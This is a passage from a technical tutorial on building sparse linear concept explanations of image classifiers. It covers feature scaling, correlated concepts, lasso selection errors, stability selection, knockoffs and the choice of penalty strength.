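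Another is to weight the photographs so that the class and the rest count equally, which many software libraries call "balanced". In a one-against-the-rest fit, the miscount at zero becomes $n/4$ times the difference between the concept's frequency inside the class and outside it. "Floor" has a difference of 0.33 for kitchens and 0.30 for wine cellars, so the two classes have almost the same threshold. But because the 100 wine-cellar photographs carry as much weight as the other 9,900, the explanation will predict wine cellars more often than the network does, which can lower its overall fidelity.

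### Three ways to scale a yes/no concept

Statistical software often standardises features by default or leaves yes/no features unscaled, and this choice can determine the result. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) analysed how each choice affects rare yes/no features. They divide each feature by $v_j^{\delta}$, where $v_j = q_j(1-q_j)$ is its variance. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives no scaling, $\delta = 1/2$ gives standardisation, and $\delta = 1$ gives variance scaling.

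Take squared error, uncorrelated features and no noise, and let $w_j^*$ be the true weight. Converted back to the yes/no scale, their lasso solution is

$$w_j = \operatorname{sign}(w_j^*)\,\max\Big(\lvert w_j^*\rvert - \frac{\lambda}{n\,v_j^{\,1-\delta}},\; 0\Big).$$

Without scaling, the penalty shrinks the weight of "dishwasher" by 12.8 times as much as the weight of "floor", because that is the ratio of their variances. Standardising reduces this factor to 3.6. With variance scaling, $v_j$ drops out and the penalty shrinks both weights by $\lambda/n$.

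In the kitchen example, the three choices compare different quantities at entry:

| Scaling | What the penalty compares | floor | dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | covariance | 0.030 | 0.0168 |
| Standardising | covariance divided by the concept's standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Variance scaling | covariance divided by the concept's variance | 0.12 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the value for "dishwasher" is 0.86 because kitchens make up 94% of the photographs with a dishwasher and 8% of those without one. For "floor", the shares are 16% and 4%. Variance scaling therefore ranks concepts by how much the class's share changes when the concept is present, regardless of how few photographs contain it.

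#### Real datasets and simulations

Larsson and Wallin compared standardising with dividing each feature by its largest absolute value, which leaves yes/no features unscaled. They used four real datasets and chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. On the triazines dataset of drug molecules, dividing by the largest absolute value gave zero weight to all five features that had the largest weights after standardising. It dropped two of the top five on another dataset, one on Boston house prices, and none on the fourth. Only one of the 13 house-price features is yes/no, so frequency cannot explain much of the difference there.

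A simulation isolates the effect of frequency, using 500 observations and 1,000 yes/no features. Twenty of the features had a true weight of 1 and were present in 50% to 99% of observations. A feature present in 99% of observations varies as little as one present in 1%, and without scaling, the estimated weight of the 99% feature was always zero. The effect persisted when the features were correlated.

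They also turned all 13 house-price features into yes/no features and compared the order in which the lasso selected them with their ranking in an ordinary regression. The rank correlation was 0.73 with variance scaling, 0.57 with standardizing and 0.50 without scaling. The comparison favors variance scaling partly by design, because both it and the ordinary regression rank features by the size of their effect, regardless of frequency.

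#### The cost in noise

A concept that appears in only one photograph has a class share of either 0% or 100%. If that photograph shows a kitchen, the change in share is 0.9, and variance scaling ranks the concept above "dishwasher". Standardising gives it a value of only 0.009.

Larsson and Wallin's formula for the probability of selection shows how serious this can be. For a feature with no true effect and normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to

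$$\Pr(\text{selected}) = 2\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{\lambda\, v_j^{\,\delta - 1/2}}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Standardising makes $v_j$ disappear, so useless concepts all have the same chance of selection. Variance scaling does not. If $\lambda$ gives a useless concept in half of the photographs a 0.3% chance, one in 2% of the photographs has a 40% chance.

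Standardising equalises the risk of false selections and variance scaling equalises shrinkage, but no single scaling does both. In simulations with several true signals, variance scaling found more of the unbalanced signals but also selected more false ones. On real data, a method equivalent to variance scaling for yes/no features generally gave poor predictions. Choosing $\delta$ by cross-validation gave the lowest error on most of the datasets.

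#### The elastic net needs weighted penalties

Scaling cannot make both parts of the elastic net independent of frequency, because the L1 part requires division by the variance and the squared part requires division by the standard deviation. Larsson and Wallin instead leave the features alone and weight the penalties:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_j v_j \lvert w_j\rvert + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j v_j w_j^2 .$$

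In the uncorrelated, noiseless case, $v_j$ then cancels because it appears in every term of the solution. Here too, rare features have noisier weights.

#### How far the results reach

The proofs assume squared error and uncorrelated features. Larsson and Wallin's simulations suggest that correlation matters little, and they describe their logistic regression results as initial support. The entry calculation for kitchens holds exactly for cross-entropy, but their equal-shrinkage result may not.

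They present their paper as the first on normalisation and penalised regression with yes/no data. *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* (2025) likewise reports finding no earlier work on how feature scales affect the lasso. But *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions* (2018) had already warned of the underlying problem, which is that selection methods may never choose a rare feature, no matter how strongly it is associated with the outcome.

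### The grouped penalty has the same bias

The grouped penalty compares $\lambda$ with the combined length of a concept's miscounts. Before any concept has entered, this length is

$$\lVert g_{j\cdot}\rVert = n\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}\;\sqrt{\sum_c r_{jc}^2\,p_c(1-p_c)} .$$

The concept's frequency appears in the same factor as under L1, so standardising removes it here too. Larsson and Wallin's noiseless result also applies. With squared error and uncorrelated concepts, each row's length shrinks by $\lambda/(n v_j^{1-\delta})$, and variance scaling makes that amount the same for every concept.

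Rare classes have little influence on the second factor. A given correlation with "wine cellar" contributes about a ninth as much to the sum as the same correlation with "kitchen". The standard grouped penalty applies a single $\lambda$ to the whole row rather than one per class, so any correction has to go into the loss as class weights.

The usual advice for the group lasso favours standardising. *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models* (2012) reports theoretical and empirical arguments for making the columns within each group uncorrelated and equal in length before fitting. For a row of $W$, which involves only one concept, this amounts to standardising that concept. Variance scaling, which is meant to equalise shrinkage, would depart from that advice.

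No equivalent of the noise results has been proven for rows of class weights. A useless concept has a small random miscount in every class, and the row's length combines these miscounts, so variance scaling could be riskier with 365 classes than with one. *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018) simulates the group lasso with highly unbalanced data, but each of its groups contains the categories of one variable, not one concept's weights across classes.

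### Common concepts in ELUDE and UFO

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues remarked that the L1 penalty lets their explanation of the 365-scene classifier focus more on concepts that occur more often, and that many predictions rely on "floor" and "sky".

The settings for the 16 scene groups show how strongly the penalty favoured common concepts. With $\lambda = 100$ and a group containing a tenth of the 11,839 photographs, a concept in 150 photographs, the minimum allowed, can enter first only if at least 116 of them (77%) belong to the group. A concept in half of all photographs needs only 11.7%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. These figures ignore liblinear's penalty on the constant, which has a small effect.

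It is even harder for rare concepts to provide evidence against a class. If a concept appears in 150 photographs but never in the group, its expected count there is 15 and its actual count is zero, so the miscount is only 15. In a group of 300 photographs, a concept's absence can produce a miscount above 100 only if the concept appears in more than a third of the whole dataset. This helps explain why the columns for poorly explained groups contain so little besides sky, floor, wall and tree.

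#### The comparison with an earlier method

The remark in *ELUDE* comes from a comparison with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, an earlier method that learns a direction in the network's features for each concept. Both methods selected from the same list of concepts. For "embassy", the strongest concepts were streetlight, windows, balcony, curb, mosque and slats in the earlier method, and building, stairway, box, board, hedge and floor in *ELUDE*.

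The methods differ in more than the penalty. The earlier method uses learned directions instead of yes/no labels. It also allows only positive weights, so it could not use "sky" as evidence against an indoor scene. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the reliance on "floor" and "sky" is due to the penalty.

#### Frequency, size and learnability

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured three properties of the concepts in each explanation. Frequency was the share of photographs containing the concept, and size was the share of the image it filled. Learnability was how well a model could predict the concept from the network's features.

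Explanations based on yes/no labels generally selected concepts that were more frequent, larger and easier to learn than those based on probabilities or raw scores. Explanations based on probabilities also selected concepts that were more frequent, larger and easier to learn than those based on raw scores when fitted to the network's full output, but not always when fitted to the top class.

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the difference in frequency to the encoding. A yes/no label carries little information if it is almost always 0, whereas a learned score varies from photograph to photograph even when the concept is rare. They also suggest that larger concepts may be easier for a classifier to learn, and so more likely to be used.

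The encoding would matter even without a penalty. Suppose "oven glove" appears in 0.1% of photographs, all of them kitchens. Its correlation with "kitchen" is 0.095, so it accounts for 0.9% of the variation in the class, compared with 4% for "floor". An exhaustive search would choose "floor", and so would a fair penalty, because "oven glove" is 0 in 99.9% of photographs and cannot help distinguish the kitchens among them. The search would, however, choose "dishwasher" over "floor", so it is the penalty that makes "dishwasher" enter late when the labels are unscaled.

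*UFO* used the same penalty formula for all three encodings, which supports the view that encoding matters. But changing the encoding also changed the scale of the concepts, and the candidate lists differed. The penalty may also have contributed. *UFO* used a squared penalty rather than L1, but Larsson and Wallin show that a squared penalty also shrinks rare yes/no features more than common ones when the features are unscaled.

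Size and learnability need a different explanation because the penalty includes neither. A lamp is labeled 1 whether it fills half of the image or a corner of it. With yes/no labels, the part of *UFO*'s loss that mimics the network does not use the predicted concepts, so it does not depend on how well they can be learned. Large, learnable concepts may therefore be overrepresented because they are also common, or because the network responds to them. Comparing selected and unselected concepts of similar frequency would help distinguish these explanations.

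### Preparing the concepts

The following procedure keeps the effects of frequency visible and makes it possible to check how much they matter.

1. Set a minimum frequency as a number of photographs, counting only those used for fitting. *ELUDE* required 150 and *UFO* 20. If a class contains 10% of the photographs, the class's share among 20 photographs with an unrelated concept will typically miss 10% by about 7 percentage points. With 150 photographs the typical error is about 2.5 points. Apply the same minimum to the photographs without the concept, since a label that is almost always 1 has the same problem. Dropping rare concepts has a cost, and *New Computational and Statistical Aspects of Regularized Regression* (2019) warns that it may discard a lot of information. Where several rare concepts have a natural parent, merging them is often better. "Oven glove" and "tea towel", for example,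 could become "kitchen textile".

2. Standardise the yes/no concepts for the main fit. This removes the direct advantage of common concepts without giving useless rare ones a better chance than useless common ones. Variance scaling is reasonable if every concept appears in many photographs and the reader cares most about the size of each effect. For an elastic net, weight the penalties instead. Leave the constants unpenalised, and convert the weights back to the yes/no scale before showing them to anyone, by dividing each weight by the number that divided its concept. A standardised weight of 0.28 for "dishwasher" means that a dishwasher adds $0.28/0.14 = 2.0$ to the score.

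3. Decide whether rare classes should count for more. If the explanation only has to match as many outputs as possible, leave the classes unweighted and expect some nearly empty columns under L1. If readers will look up individual classes, use a separate $\lambda$ for each class with L1, or class weights with the grouped penalty. Very rare classes may have too few photographs for either correction to help, and it is better to label such a class as unexplained than to print a column built on a handful of images.

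4. Fit the explanation again with a different scaling, such as no scaling, and adjust $\lambda$ until it has the same number of concepts as the main fit. The same $\lambda$ would not be comparable, because rescaling the concepts changes what each unit of weight costs. Print the two lists side by side with each concept's frequency. If "floor" appears only in the unscaled list and "dishwasher" only in the standardised one, their places depend on the preparation of the data, and a reader should not take either list as the classifier's own ranking.

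## What happens when concepts overlap or are irrelevant

Standardising the concepts makes an L1 penalty apply more evenly to rare and common ones, but the penalty still often keeps only one of two concepts that tend to appear in the same photographs. For example, most photographs with a pillow also show a bed, so if a network responds to one of these objects, the other predicts the network's outputs almost as well.

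### Bed or pillow

Suppose that every photograph with a bed also has a pillow, and vice versa, so the two columns of labels are identical. The explanation's scores then depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the best sum for bedrooms is 2.0, the splits (2.0, 0), (1.0, 1.0) and (0.5, 1.5) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, $2\lambda$. Only splits with opposite signs, such as (3.0, −1.0), have a larger penalty. The software therefore determines which of the tied splits is returned. If it starts from zero, coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, assigns the whole 2.0 to whichever concept comes first in the file.

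When the columns differ slightly, the choice depends on the few photographs that contain one concept without the other. Take 10,000 probe photographs, of which the network calls 200 bedrooms. "Bed" appears in 200 photographs and "pillow" in 200, with 190 in common, and the network calls 150 of those 190 bedrooms. That leaves ten photographs with only a bed and ten with only a pillow. With squared error and $\lambda = 100$, the weights are:

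| Bedrooms among the ten bed-only photographs | Bedrooms among the ten pillow-only photographs | Weight of "bed" | Weight of "pillow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.28 |

In general, for two positively correlated concepts of equal frequency that are both evidence for the class, the weaker one stays at zero if

$$c_1 - c_2 \;\ge\; (1-\rho)(c_1 - \lambda),$$

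where $\rho$ is their correlation and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the sizes of their miscounts before either has entered. Here $\rho$ is 0.95, and a lead of three photographs is enough to eliminate the other concept.

A lead that small can easily be luck. Suppose the network classifies each of the 20 photographs as a bedroom with a probability of 60%, whichever kind it is. In about a quarter of samples, one concept still leads by three or more and survives alone, and each concept is equally likely to be the survivor. At $\lambda = 120$, a lead of two is enough, which occurs in half of samples. At $\lambda = 140$, a lead of one is enough, which occurs in 82% of samples. In this example, a stronger penalty makes the choice of concept depend more on the sample.

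Grouping the weights across classes does not solve this problem, because "bed" and "pillow" are still separate groups, but it does make the choice between them more consistent across classes. If their columns are identical, L1 can use "bed" for bedrooms and "pillow" for hotel rooms without increasing the penalty. The grouped penalty is lower when both classes use "bed", both use "pillow", or both use the same mixture of the two. Putting both concepts into one group would keep or drop them together, but somebody would have to define such groups in advance.

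### When the wrong concept enters first

Keeping "bed" and dropping "pillow" is a mild error, since either concept gives the reader roughly the right explanation. A worse error can occur when a concept resembles several others at once. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) derives the conditions under which this happens.

Suppose a linear model with a few non-zero weights generated the outputs. Call the concepts with those weights relevant and the rest irrelevant. For each irrelevant concept, predict its values from the relevant ones by ordinary regression, and add up the regression coefficients, reversing the sign of any that belongs to a concept with a negative true weight. Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition requires this total to be smaller than 1 in size. In symbols,

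$$\left|\, C_{jA}\, C_{AA}^{-1}\, \operatorname{sign}(w_A) \right| < 1 \quad \text{for every irrelevant concept } j,$$

where $A$ is the set of relevant concepts, $w_A$ holds their true weights, $C_{AA}$ holds the correlations among them and $C_{jA}$ holds their correlations with concept $j$. If the condition holds with some margin, a suitable $\lambda$ finds the right concepts with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. If the total exceeds 1, the probability of finding them at any $\lambda$ does not approach 1, however many photographs there are.

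Their smallest failing case has three features. In terms of concept scores, let a network's bedroom score be $2 \times \text{bed} + 3 \times \text{lamp}$ plus noise, with the two scores uncorrelated. A third score, for "nightstand", has no effect on the network but tends to be high when the others are:

$$\text{nightstand} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{bed} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{lamp} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{noise}.$$

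The total is $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$, so the condition fails. One unit of "nightstand" stands in for two-thirds of a unit each of "bed" and "lamp", and it costs $\lambda$ where they would cost $\tfrac{4}{3}\lambda$. With unlimited data and the penalty measured per photograph, the weights change as follows when $\lambda$ falls:

| $\lambda$ | bed | lamp | nightstand |
|---|---|---|---|
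| 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

As the penalty decreases, "nightstand" enters the model first and drops out only when the penalty reaches zero. For $\lambda$ between 0.67 and 2.33, a reader would conclude that the network uses lamps and nightstands but not beds. In Zhao and Yu's simulation with 1,000 observations, the irrelevant feature also entered first, and it never dropped out.

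If the true weight of "bed" is −2 instead, the total is $-\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$ and L1 excludes "nightstand". The correlations between the concepts are the same in both cases, so nobody can check the condition from the concept labels alone.

To see how often the condition holds, Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices. With 32 features, it held in 83% of them when four features were relevant, 22% when eight were and 1.3% when 16 were. With 128 features, of which 32 were relevant, it held in less than 1%. Correlations between concept labels are not random, so these rates are only a warning that the condition may fail for concepts. The condition always holds when every correlation is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, where $k$ is the number of relevant concepts. For six relevant concepts that limit is 0.09, and the correlations between pieces of furniture found in the same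 room are unlikely to be that small.

Zhao and Yu attribute this to the shrinkage of the relevant weights, which leaves a remainder that a correlated concept can explain. They mention a remedy that suits short lists, which is to choose a shortlist with a weaker L1 penalty and then search its subsets directly. In the example, $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps all three concepts, and a search would find that "bed" and "lamp" suffice without "nightstand". A shortlist of 16 concepts has 65,536 subsets, which would take about a minute to search at a thousand fits per second. The search still cannot choose reliably between two concepts that fit equally well.

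### False selections without any overlap

Shrinkage can cause irrelevant features to be selected even when all features are independent. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features, 200 of which had a true weight of 4, with noise of standard deviation 1. Selecting the relevant features should be easy here, because ranking all the features by their ordinary least-squares weights puts those 200 on top with near certainty.

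L1 did much worse. In each of 100 runs, an irrelevant feature entered before 44% of the relevant ones had. On average, only 32 relevant features entered before the first irrelevant one. By the time the last relevant feature entered, between 22 and 54 irrelevant ones had also entered, making up 15% of the selection on average. A second simulation had 250 observations and 1,000 features, of which only 18 were relevant. By the time all 18 had entered, 13.4% of the selected features were irrelevant. Removing the noise reduced this to 1.7%, but a quarter of runs still selected at least one irrelevant feature.

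The cause is what Su and colleagues call shrinkage noise. Each shrunken weight leaves part of its feature's effect unexplained, and these leftovers match irrelevant features by chance. Following their argument, suppose all $k$ relevant features are in the model and there are $n$ observations. Leaving out the noise in the data, the gradient for an irrelevant feature then has a standard deviation of roughly

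$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}},$$

and the feature enters if its gradient exceeds $\lambda$. In the first simulation the standard deviation is half of $\lambda$, so about 4% of the 800 irrelevant features should enter. That is 35 features, or 15% of the selection, which matches the simulated average.

The formula also suggests when this matters for concepts. With 16 relevant concepts and the 11,839 photographs that *ELUDE* used for fitting, the standard deviation is under 4% of $\lambda$, and shrinkage noise is negligible. With 300 hand-labelled photographs and 300 concepts, 50 of them relevant, about six irrelevant concepts would get in. For a large probe dataset, overlap is therefore the greater danger. (Su and colleagues' proofs assume squared error and normally distributed features, though they say L1-penalised logistic regression has the same problem.)

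### Removing overlapping concepts first

The simplest remedy is to prune the list of concepts before fitting. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this in *UFO* even though they used a grouped penalty. They calculated the correlation between every pair of concepts and took the 90th percentile as a threshold. They then went through the concepts one by one, keeping each unless its correlation with a concept they had already kept exceeded the threshold.

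Pruning overlapping concepts makes the result more stable and easier to explain, with fewer near-synonyms. But the threshold is relative to the other pairs. The 309 candidate concepts form 47,586 pairs, and about 4,760 of them exceed the 90th percentile however weak their correlations are. The order of the concepts also matters, because pruning keeps the first concept of an overlapping pair whether or not the network responds to it. Comparing concepts only in pairs can also miss an overlapping concept like "nightstand", whose correlation is only 0.67 with "bed" and 0.67 with "lamp".

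Ramaswamy and colleagues found, to their surprise, that yes/no labels and learned concept scores gave very different correlations, so each encoding had its own candidate list. "Bed" and "pillow" both stayed on the list for yes/no labels after pruning. With concept probabilities, the three strongest concepts for "bedroom" in the full-output explanation were "bulletin board", "counter" and "footbridge". The pruning may have removed "bed" and "pillow" from the list for probabilities, or the fitting may have given them less weight than those three.

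Merging two overlapping concepts is often better than pruning one of them. Readers can see from a single concept called "bed or pillow" that the data cannot separate the two, which they would not learn from "bed" alone.

### Sharing the weight between concepts

The elastic net adds a squared penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$, to the L1 penalty. Since $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2 + 0^2$, identical concepts now get equal weights. For similar concepts that both survive with the same sign, the weights cannot differ by more than

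$$\lvert w_1 - w_2 \rvert \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}\,\lVert r \rVert ,$$

where $r$ is the vector of remaining errors and each concept's column has length 1.

The squared part keeps both concepts only if it is large enough. In the first row of the bed and pillow table, "pillow" stays at zero until $\lambda_2$ reaches about 5, or 5% of the L1 part. The 99:1 mix in the bottleneck models of De Santis and colleagues would still drop "pillow" here. Increasing the squared part makes the explanation more stable, but it also lengthens the list and shrinks the weights further. It does not show which of the two concepts the network uses.

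#### Concept dropout

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* reports that sparse weights made its model, UCBM, rely too heavily on a single concept. This happened even though UCBM already used an elastic net with the same 99:1 mix, which is consistent with the calculation above. The remedy was concept dropout, which set each concept's score to zero with a probability of 20% during training. Because any concept could be missing, the model learned to use several.

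For a linear model with squared error, dropout is on average equivalent to a squared penalty. In the bedroom example, a dropout rate of 20% adds a $\lambda_2$ of about 50, ten times the minimum at which "pillow" enters the model. The weights become 0.15 for "bed" and 0.09 for "pillow". The equivalence is only approximate for UCBM because it uses cross-entropy.

In UCBM's tests on ImageNet, accuracy was best at an intermediate dropout rate, and higher rates made the model less sparse. Dropout is therefore useful for building a classifier, but it could mislead when explaining a finished one, because it spreads the weight over several concepts even if the network depends on only one.

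#### An entropy penalty

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, argue that L1 penalises concepts unrelated to the class too little. They train a small neural network for each class and turn the sizes of its weights into importance shares that add up to 1, so one concept's share can grow only if others shrink. Their penalty is the entropy of these shares, which is lowest when one concept has the whole share.

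The evidence comes from an artificial table with eight rows and four yes/no features. The class depends only on whether exactly one of the first two features is present. With an L1 penalty, the third feature still received a relevance score of about 0.99 out of 1, while the entropy penalty removed it.

Although the third feature is unnecessary, it is related to the class. The class is absent in both rows that contain the feature, which gives a correlation of −0.33, as strong as the first feature's +0.33. The networks also had two hidden layers, and Barbiero and colleagues used the same small multiplier for both penalties, although the penalties are on different scales. In a linear explanation with enough photographs, a concept that is unrelated to both the class and the other concepts has a miscount near zero, and L1 leaves it out. An entropy penalty would also make the bed and pillow problem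 worse, because it is lowest when one of them gets all the weight.

### Repeating the selection on half the photographs

Stability selection, which the statisticians Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, measures how much the choice depends on the sample. For concepts, it works as follows:

1. Draw half of the probe photographs at random.
2. Fit the explanation with a penalty strength that keeps about $m$ concepts, and record which ones survive.
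3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep the concepts that survived in at least a share $\pi$ of the fits, typically between 60% and 90%.

With $p$ candidate concepts, the expected number of irrelevant concepts in the final list is at most

$$\frac{m^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

A concept that survives in a share $\pi$ of all halves must survive in both halves of at least a share $2\pi - 1$ of the splits. If an irrelevant concept survives in one half with a probability of at most $m/p$, it survives in both with a probability of at most $(m/p)^2$. Dividing this by $2\pi - 1$ gives an upper bound on the probability that the concept passes the cut-off, and multiplying by the number of concepts, $p$, gives an upper bound on the expected number of irrelevant concepts that pass. For 112 concepts, with $m = 10$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is about 1.1.

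The bound assumes that the fit is equally likely to select each irrelevant concept, and at least as likely to select a relevant concept as an irrelevant one. Frequency effects can violate the first assumption, and a concept like "nightstand" violates both. The fit would select it in nearly every half of the data, so resampling would only make it look more trustworthy.

Overlap also lowers each concept's survival rate, because one concept can be selected in place of another. In the bedroom example at $\lambda = 140$, at least one of "bed" and "pillow" survives in every sample, but each survives in only 59% of them. If the random halves behaved like those samples, a cut-off of 60% would remove both. Counting how often at least one member of an overlapping set survives avoids this, and the separate counts then show how interchangeable the members are.

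### Testing concepts against decoys

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, limit the expected share of false concepts among those selected by giving each concept a decoy, or knockoff. The decoys reproduce the correlations among the real concepts but contain no information about the class beyond what the real concepts provide. Swapping any set of concepts with their decoys would leave the joint distribution of concepts and decoys unchanged.

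They fit one L1-penalised model to the concepts and decoys together and calculate, for each concept,

$$D_j = \lvert w_j \rvert - \lvert \tilde{w}_j \rvert ,$$

where $\tilde{w}_j$ is the decoy's weight. An irrelevant concept is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of decoys that win by a margin of at least $t$ therefore estimates the number of irrelevant concepts that win by that much. To keep the expected false share below a target $\alpha$, the method uses the smallest $t$ for which

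$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : D_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : D_j \ge t\}} \le \alpha ,$$

and selects the concepts with $D_j \ge t$.

To test this, Xu and colleagues generated artificial class labels from a few randomly chosen concepts, so they knew which concepts were relevant. The concepts were learned from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. The knockoff method kept the share of false selections below the 10% target, while L1-penalised logistic regression exceeded it in most settings. The knockoff method also found more of the relevant concepts as their effects grew stronger.

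On real classes, the method was less useful for producing a short list. It selected more than 80% of the concepts, because a concept counts as irrelevant only if its true weight is exactly zero, and almost every learned concept is slightly related to the class. For recognising coloured digits, it kept "color" and "brightness". Adding an L1 term while learning the concepts removed those two and shortened the lists, but this is not possible when the explanation uses existing human labels.

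The method has two further limits. The fraction above can fall to 10% only if at least ten concepts are selected, so an explanation with six concepts can't have a 10% guarantee. If "bed" and "pillow" nearly coincide, the decoy for "bed" must have the same correlation with "pillow" as "bed" does. This makes the decoy almost a copy of "bed", so "bed" can't clearly outperform it.

Xu and colleagues predict class labels rather than a trained classifier's outputs. The same steps would work with a network's outputs as the target, but good decoys are harder to make for yes/no labels than for normally distributed scores.

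### Reading a zero weight

A zero weight does not show that the classifier ignores the concept. In the first row of the bed and pillow table, "pillow" has a weight of zero, but on its own it would account for 59% of the variation in the network's bedroom outputs, compared with 62% for "bed".

The publisher of an explanation can show where concepts overlap by listing substitutes beside each selected concept. To find substitutes for "bed", the publisher can remove it from the candidate list, refit with the same penalty strength, and note which concept replaces it and how much fidelity changes. If "pillow" replaces it and fidelity barely changes, the entry should read "bed (or pillow)". Determining which of the two the network responds to requires photographs that contain only one of them, and this example has just 20.

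## Setting the penalty strength, fitting and refitting

Once the concepts are ready, the usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to fit the explanation at many values, starting from one that removes every concept, and pick one of the fits. This series of fits is called the regularisation path.

### Fitting the path

The path starts at $\lambda_{\max}$, the smallest penalty strength at which every weight is zero. To find it, fit the constants alone and calculate every concept's miscount for every class, $g_{jc}$. The starting values are

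$$\lambda_{\max}^{\text{L1}} = \max_{j,c}\, \lvert g_{jc} \rvert, \qquad \lambda_{\max}^{\text{grouped}} = \max_j \sqrt{\sum_c g_{jc}^2}.$$

In the earlier example of 300 photographs with a bed, the miscounts for the three classes were 165, 70 and 95, ignoring signs. If no other concept has larger miscounts, the L1 path starts at 165 and the grouped path at 203.

These formulas assume a loss summed over photographs, as Simon and colleagues define it. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry average the loss instead in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), which divides $\lambda_{\max}$ by the number of photographs. For an elastic net, they also divide it by $\alpha$, the L1 share of the penalty. A published $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the loss is summed or averaged. *ELUDE*'s value of 100, with 11,839 photographs, would be 0.0084 on the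 averaged scale.

The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside some photographs for validation. Wong and colleagues used 10% of their training data.
2. Choose a series of values that falls from $\lambda_{\max}$ by a constant ratio. Wong and colleagues used 100 values down to 0.1% of $\lambda_{\max}$, each about 7% below the last. Srivastava and colleagues used 50 values down to 0.2%, in steps of about 12%.
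3. Fit the explanation at each value, starting from the previous solution. Neighbouring solutions are similar, so each fit needs few updates. Simon and colleagues add that this makes the algorithm more stable when features are correlated.
4. At each value, record the fidelity on the validation photographs, the concepts per class and the total concepts.
5. Stop well before $\lambda$ reaches zero, where the weights become unreliable and the fits slow. Simon and colleagues stop at 5% of $\lambda_{\max}$.

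Software can save more time by skipping concepts that are unlikely to enter. If the last grouped fit used $\lambda = 100$ and the next uses 97, the rule that Simon and colleagues use skips any concept whose combined miscount was at most 94 in the last fit. When $\lambda$ falls by 3, a miscount rarely grows by more than 3, so the concept's miscount should not exceed the new threshold of 97. The rule can fail, so the algorithm checks every concept at the end and restores any it wrongly skipped.

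### Choosing a point on the path

Here is an invented path for a classifier with 16 classes and 112 candidate concepts:

| $\lambda$ | Fidelity | Concepts per class | Total concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 38% | 1.1 | 6 |
| 200 | 55% | 2.4 | 14 |
| 100 | 66% | 5.0 | 31 |
| 50 | 71% | 9.6 | 52 |
| 25 | 74% | 18 | 78 |
| 12.5 | 75% | 31 | 97 |
| 6.25 | 74% | 47 | 108 |

#### The bend in the curve

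In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues plotted fidelity against the number of non-zero weights and chose a point where the slope changed sharply. They set scikit-learn's $C$, which is $1/\lambda$, to these values:

| Classifier | $C$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 scene groups | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0084 |
| 365 scenes | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0008 |
| Birds, bottleneck model | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.0007 |
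| Birds, ResNet18 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.0007 |

The penalty has to be weaker when there are more classes, because each class has fewer photographs. The 365 scene classes average 32 photographs each, so $\lambda = 100$ would have left most of them with few or no nonzero weights in their columns.

Finding the bend takes judgement. In the invented path, each halving of $\lambda$ adds 17, 11, 5, 3 and then 1 point of fidelity, so one person might stop at 100 and another at 50. The curve for overall fidelity can also level off while the explanation fails for whole classes, as it did for seven of *ELUDE*'s 16 groups. Plotting a curve for each class would reveal these failures.

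#### Within 5% of the best

Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest model whose validation accuracy is no more than 5% below the best on the path. This rule is easier to reproduce than looking for a bend, if everyone reads "5%" the same way. The best accuracy in the invented path is 75%. If "5%" means five percentage points, the cutoff is 70% and the rule selects $\lambda = 50$. If it means 5% of the best accuracy, the cutoff is 71.25% and the rule selects $\lambda = 25$, which adds 26 concepts.

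They applied the rule to the last layer of several networks, using the networks' own unnamed features instead of concepts. The accuracy of a ResNet50 for ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. On ten classes from Places365, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%. This second drop exceeds the rule's five-point limit because the limit applies to the loss on validation photographs relative to the best model on the path, whereas these figures compare the sparse layer with the original one on test photographs.

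Wong and colleagues describe the threshold as illustrative. It would be too loose for an explanation with low fidelity. If the best match is 46%, giving up five points loses more than a tenth of the outputs that the explanation gets right.

#### A target count

Researchers usually tune bottleneck models to use a target number of concepts per class. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* chose $\lambda$ to leave 25 to 35, and Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) still compare models at about 30 in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*. Srivastava and colleagues aim for five.

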